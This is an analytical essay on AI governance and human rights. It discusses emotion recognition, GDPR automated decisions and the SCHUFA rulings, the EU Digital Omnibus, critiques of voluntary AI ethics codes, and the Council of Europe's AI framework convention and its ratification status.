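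ARTICLE 19 later became far more sceptical of emotion recognition. In *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market that Marda co-wrote, it called the technology's foundations pseudoscientific and asked for a ban. The study is mostly about faces and voices, but its central objection, that outward signs don't reliably show what someone feels, applies to typing too.

In 2018 the worry was that emotion-recognition software would find out what people felt. If it can't, the legal argument changes, because an employer may punish someone for a feeling the software wrongly attributed to them, and a government will struggle to show that using the software is necessary for anything. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

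### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to serious decisions "based solely" on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

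The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank can say that a human decided even if an employee only glanced at a score and clicked "refuse". ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International note that the EU's data protection authorities had already proposed in draft guidance that human involvement must be meaningful. That proposal left another gap, in cases where one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

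A German case tested this gap. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. If this was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. It might apply to the bank, but the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

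The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. They left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

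The ruling closes much of the gap between the company that calculates a score and the lender that uses it, but it does not ban credit scores. It does not cover a lender that gives the score little weight, and an applicant will find it hard to prove how much weight the score had. A second judgment, in February 2025, made this somewhat easier. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

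### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now revising these protections. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which it said would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package has two parts that have moved at different speeds. The part on AI became law in July 2026 and delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

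The part on data protection is still a proposal. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU presents it as a simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. That may take some time, because MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates MEPs on privacy.

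The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person behind it. A company holding a list of someone's apps without a name could then argue that data protection law did not apply to the list, even if another company could easily identify the owner. The member states kept the existing definition, but they agreed to make it easier to use sensitive data in training AI, which the campaign group noyb attacks in *AI* (2026) as "massive loopholes".

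The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the member states had dropped this change. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) again describes Article 22 as a right. But its explanatory text seems to keep another of the Commission's ideas, that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That passage was unchanged in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

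If the idea is kept, a bank could more easily justify using software alone to refuse loans, even when loan officers are available to decide. Applicants could still demand that a person review the refusal, but they would first have to know that software had made it.

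## Voluntary ethics codes and a binding treaty

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International had worked on ethics codes before they criticised them. Both made submissions to the IEEE's standards project, and ARTICLE 19 belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose founders included Google and Facebook. In 2018 they praised both projects but complained that much such work had no enforcement mechanism, "whether self-imposed or through voluntary regulation". On that wording, a code could be acceptable without being law. A company could partly meet the complaint by giving an internal committee the power to stop a product.

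ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International warned in 2018 that weakly backed codes could be counterproductive, but they didn't explain why and cited only a 2017 book by the philosopher Paula Boddington. A year later, in *Governance with teeth*, ARTICLE 19 explained that companies can offer a code in place of regulation, or argue that it is too early to regulate, and keep selling their products in the meantime. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this "ethics washing".

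ARTICLE 19 was still a member of the Partnership when it published that paper in April 2019. Access Now, one of the organisations behind the Toronto Declaration, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes.

Some of the evidence in *Governance with teeth* is thin. Facebook helped found the Partnership and backed an AI ethics institute in Munich, while researchers found that the company delivered advertisements differently by race and gender. ARTICLE 19 concludes that the ethics work had "no demonstrable bearing" on Facebook's practices, but nobody knows what the company would have done without it. Microsoft said it had cut off sales on the advice of its ethics committee. That would be a real effect, but Microsoft did not disclose which sales, so outsiders can't check the claim.

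### Rights holders and duty bearers

The more useful part of *Governance with teeth* is its proposal that ethics codes name "rights holders" and "duty bearers", and give the rights holders a procedure for getting wrongs put right. Suppose a police force buys software that predicts where crimes will happen, and the supplier commits to fairness in its ethics code. The code does not establish who may complain if the software is unfair, or who must answer. Under ARTICLE 19's proposal, it would name the residents of the areas that police will patrol more heavily as rights holders, and the police and the supplier as duty bearers.

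ARTICLE 19 argues that a system can be fair in a technical sense and still violate rights. Campaigners had pressed IBM and Amazon to make facial recognition equally accurate for all racial groups. Software that met this standard would satisfy some definitions of fairness, but the police could still use it on peaceful protesters.

An oversight body needs the power to investigate, even if it has the right members. In 2018 ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International mentioned a New York City law that set up a task force to make the city's automated decisions fairer and more open to scrutiny. The task force included leading AI scientists and adopted principles of fairness and accountability. ARTICLE 19 later reported that after a full year it still could not do its job, because it had no right to investigate the systems. The task force was created by law, so weak enforcement is not limited to voluntary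 codes.

Some of ARTICLE 19's other requests are more practical than its appeal to the UN Guiding Principles. It asks companies to disclose who sits on their ethics boards and what powers the boards have, to assess how their systems affect human rights, and to audit those systems continually.

### Google's principles

Google is ARTICLE 19's main example, and later events have strengthened it. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a partnership with the US Department of Defense to improve drone targeting with AI. The company responded by publishing AI principles and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

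ARTICLE 19 complained that Google did not disclose how far it applied these principles in its work. It also pointed to Project Dragonfly, a plan for a search engine that would have left out results the Chinese government considered sensitive. In 2019 Google appointed an outside ethics board and dissolved it within days, after employees and members of the public objected to some of the appointees. ARTICLE 19 thought the appointments showed that the principles did not bind the company.

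Employee protests pushed Google into writing the principles and later helped force it to close the board. Employees could enforce the principles to some extent because Google needed their labour, but people harmed by its products have no such leverage.

In February 2025 Google dropped the list from its principles, which no longer promise to stay out of weapons or surveillance. The company partly attributed the change to global competition over AI. The revised principles still commit Google to using oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with human rights. This complicates the 2018 report's demand that codes meet the standard of human rights law, because Google's code referred to that standard both before and after the change. The company still removed the specific prohibitions, and nobody outside it had any legal means of objecting.

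### Studies of codes and commitments

*Governance with teeth* cites one experiment on whether codes affect behaviour. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

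ARTICLE 19 makes the study sound more realistic than it was by describing the participants as engineers developing new products. They were answering questions about hypothetical situations. Being told to consider a code is also a much weaker influence than working for years in a firm that enforces one. And since nobody in the experiment read human rights law, the result gives no reason to think that a treaty would have influenced developers more. It supports the complaint that ethics codes aren't enforced better than it supports the demand that rules for AI be based on human rights law.

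Starting in 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on issues such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% in this category, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

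A company that scored zero may have protected its model weights without saying so. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and ARTICLE 19 had the same difficulty with Microsoft's committee. OpenAI's score suggests that a company can document most of what it promised without a law requiring it, but companies that documented very little faced no penalty.

### Objections to a human rights approach

Even if these criticisms of voluntary codes are right, human rights law may not do better. The philosopher Cansu Canca argued in 2019 that human rights cannot replace ethics, because people need ethical reasoning to interpret rights and to choose between them when they conflict. The Strasbourg judgment on the Moscow protester gives her argument some support, because the judges asked whether the police had a "pressing social need" to search for him with facial recognition, and no treaty defines how pressing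 a need must be.

ARTICLE 19 replies that human rights are "both a legal and ethical standard", with decades of interpretation behind them. This fairly answers the objection that judges start from nothing, but it concedes much of Canca's point, since judges had to use ethical reasoning to produce those interpretations. The two may disagree less than they appear to, because ARTICLE 19 accepts that ethical principles can usefully add to the minimum that human rights law sets.

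Rights may also be too abstract to settle design questions. A lender might have to choose, for example, between a credit model that is more accurate overall and one that makes fewer mistakes about a disadvantaged group. ARTICLE 19 suggests that case law on restricting rights can guide such trade-offs, but it names no case that would help here. Courts also usually judge a system only after someone has complained about it.

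A voluntary code can be more precise than a binding treaty. The 2018 report mentions Germany's ethics code for automated driving, under which a vehicle's keeper and users decide whether anyone may pass on and use its data. Nobody could derive that rule from the Covenant's article on privacy alone, so in this case at least, the code gives an engineer clearer instructions.

Other critics dispute that human rights are universal. ARTICLE 19 makes only a comparative claim, calling them "the most universal set of values that we have". That seems right, since far more governments have accepted the Universal Declaration than have had any say in Google's principles. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha rejects the criticism that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. But she warns that the approach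 will fall short unless legislators turn rights into concrete rules where needed and strengthen enforcement.

### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) made the most ambitious attempt to do this by treaty, opening its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a 46-state organisation, separate from the EU, that established the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court.

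Suppose a welfare office uses software to refuse someone benefits. A state that has joined the AI convention must have measures in place so that:

- The office documents the system and how it uses it, and authorised bodies can see the documents.
- The applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and can complain to a competent authority.
- Someone assesses the system's risks to human rights, and keeps monitoring them once it is in use.
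- An independent body with adequate powers and resources oversees compliance.

The state must also consider whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The duties on documentation and information apply to systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", which is close to what ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International meant by "human rights critical". Neither the drafters nor the two organisations listed which systems qualify.

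Many of the duties have qualifications such as "where appropriate", but some drafts were stronger. Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that early drafts gave individuals the right to see relevant records, to have human review, and to know when they were dealing with AI. The negotiators had removed most of this by July 2023. The final text requires states only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know they are interacting with AI.

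This partly follows from the choice of a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. A 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for considering one: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The 2018 report asked for civil society to have a meaningful part in writing such rules, but civil society had only a limited part in writing the treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report on the treaty that 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers. But Stoyanova notes that the drafting group met confidentially, and cites a press report that the United States had gotten NGOs excluded from the drafting.

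The convention has no court, and a person whose government ignores it can't take a complaint under it to any international body. States must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means. Stoyanova still thinks the treaty's abstract wording need not weaken its obligations, and suggests that its principles could guide the development of human rights law. If the European Court of Human Rights used those principles to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty would gain some indirect enforcement.

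States need not apply the treaty to AI that protects their national security, and it does not cover national defence. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International had criticised the same gap in data protection law. Activities under the security exemption must be consistent with human rights law, so the three-part test still applies, but the treaty's duties on documents and complaints do not. Those duties could matter a great deal in a case like Glukhin's, where the protester had no record to prove that police had used facial recognition. The officers who found his pictures belonged to an anti-extremism unit, and a government might well claim that such a unit's work concerns national security.

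### The choice over private companies

The first published draft of the treaty, in June 2022, covered AI "regardless" of whether public bodies or private companies developed and used it. Under the final text, states must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare which option it will take.

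Those other measures can be very light. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows states to carry out the treaty partly through non-binding measures and industry agreements that encourage self-regulation. Stoyanova quotes a passage about private companies that allows "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation by asking companies to adopt ethics codes.

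Whatever measures a state chooses must still conform with the treaty's purpose, and it may not use them to limit its existing duties under human rights law. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and compares both with the duty that states already have under the European Convention to protect people from private companies. But a state that wanted to do little could argue that the treaty allows it.

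On 5 March 2024, civil society groups warned the negotiators that the treaty risked "giving companies a free pass", in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). ARTICLE 19 announced in *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* that it had joined them. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft unanimously that April, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. But the Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

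### One ratification

The convention is not in force, although some websites say that it is. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. It counts towards the five required ratifications but not the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member state.

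Fifteen member states have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. If four more governments, including at least three member states, ratified the treaty in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part in the negotiations, and states that did not can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force. The drafters wanted the text to be "globally applicable", so this lends some support to the critics who doubt that human rights standards are universal in practice.

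So far three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, which regulates companies directly. But two months after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

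The convention currently adds nothing to the protection EU law gives someone whose loan application a bank's software rejects. Once in force, it would make EU law a little harder to weaken. If the EU repealed the Act's duties on companies, it would have to meet its treaty obligations another way or leave the convention, which requires three to four months' notice.
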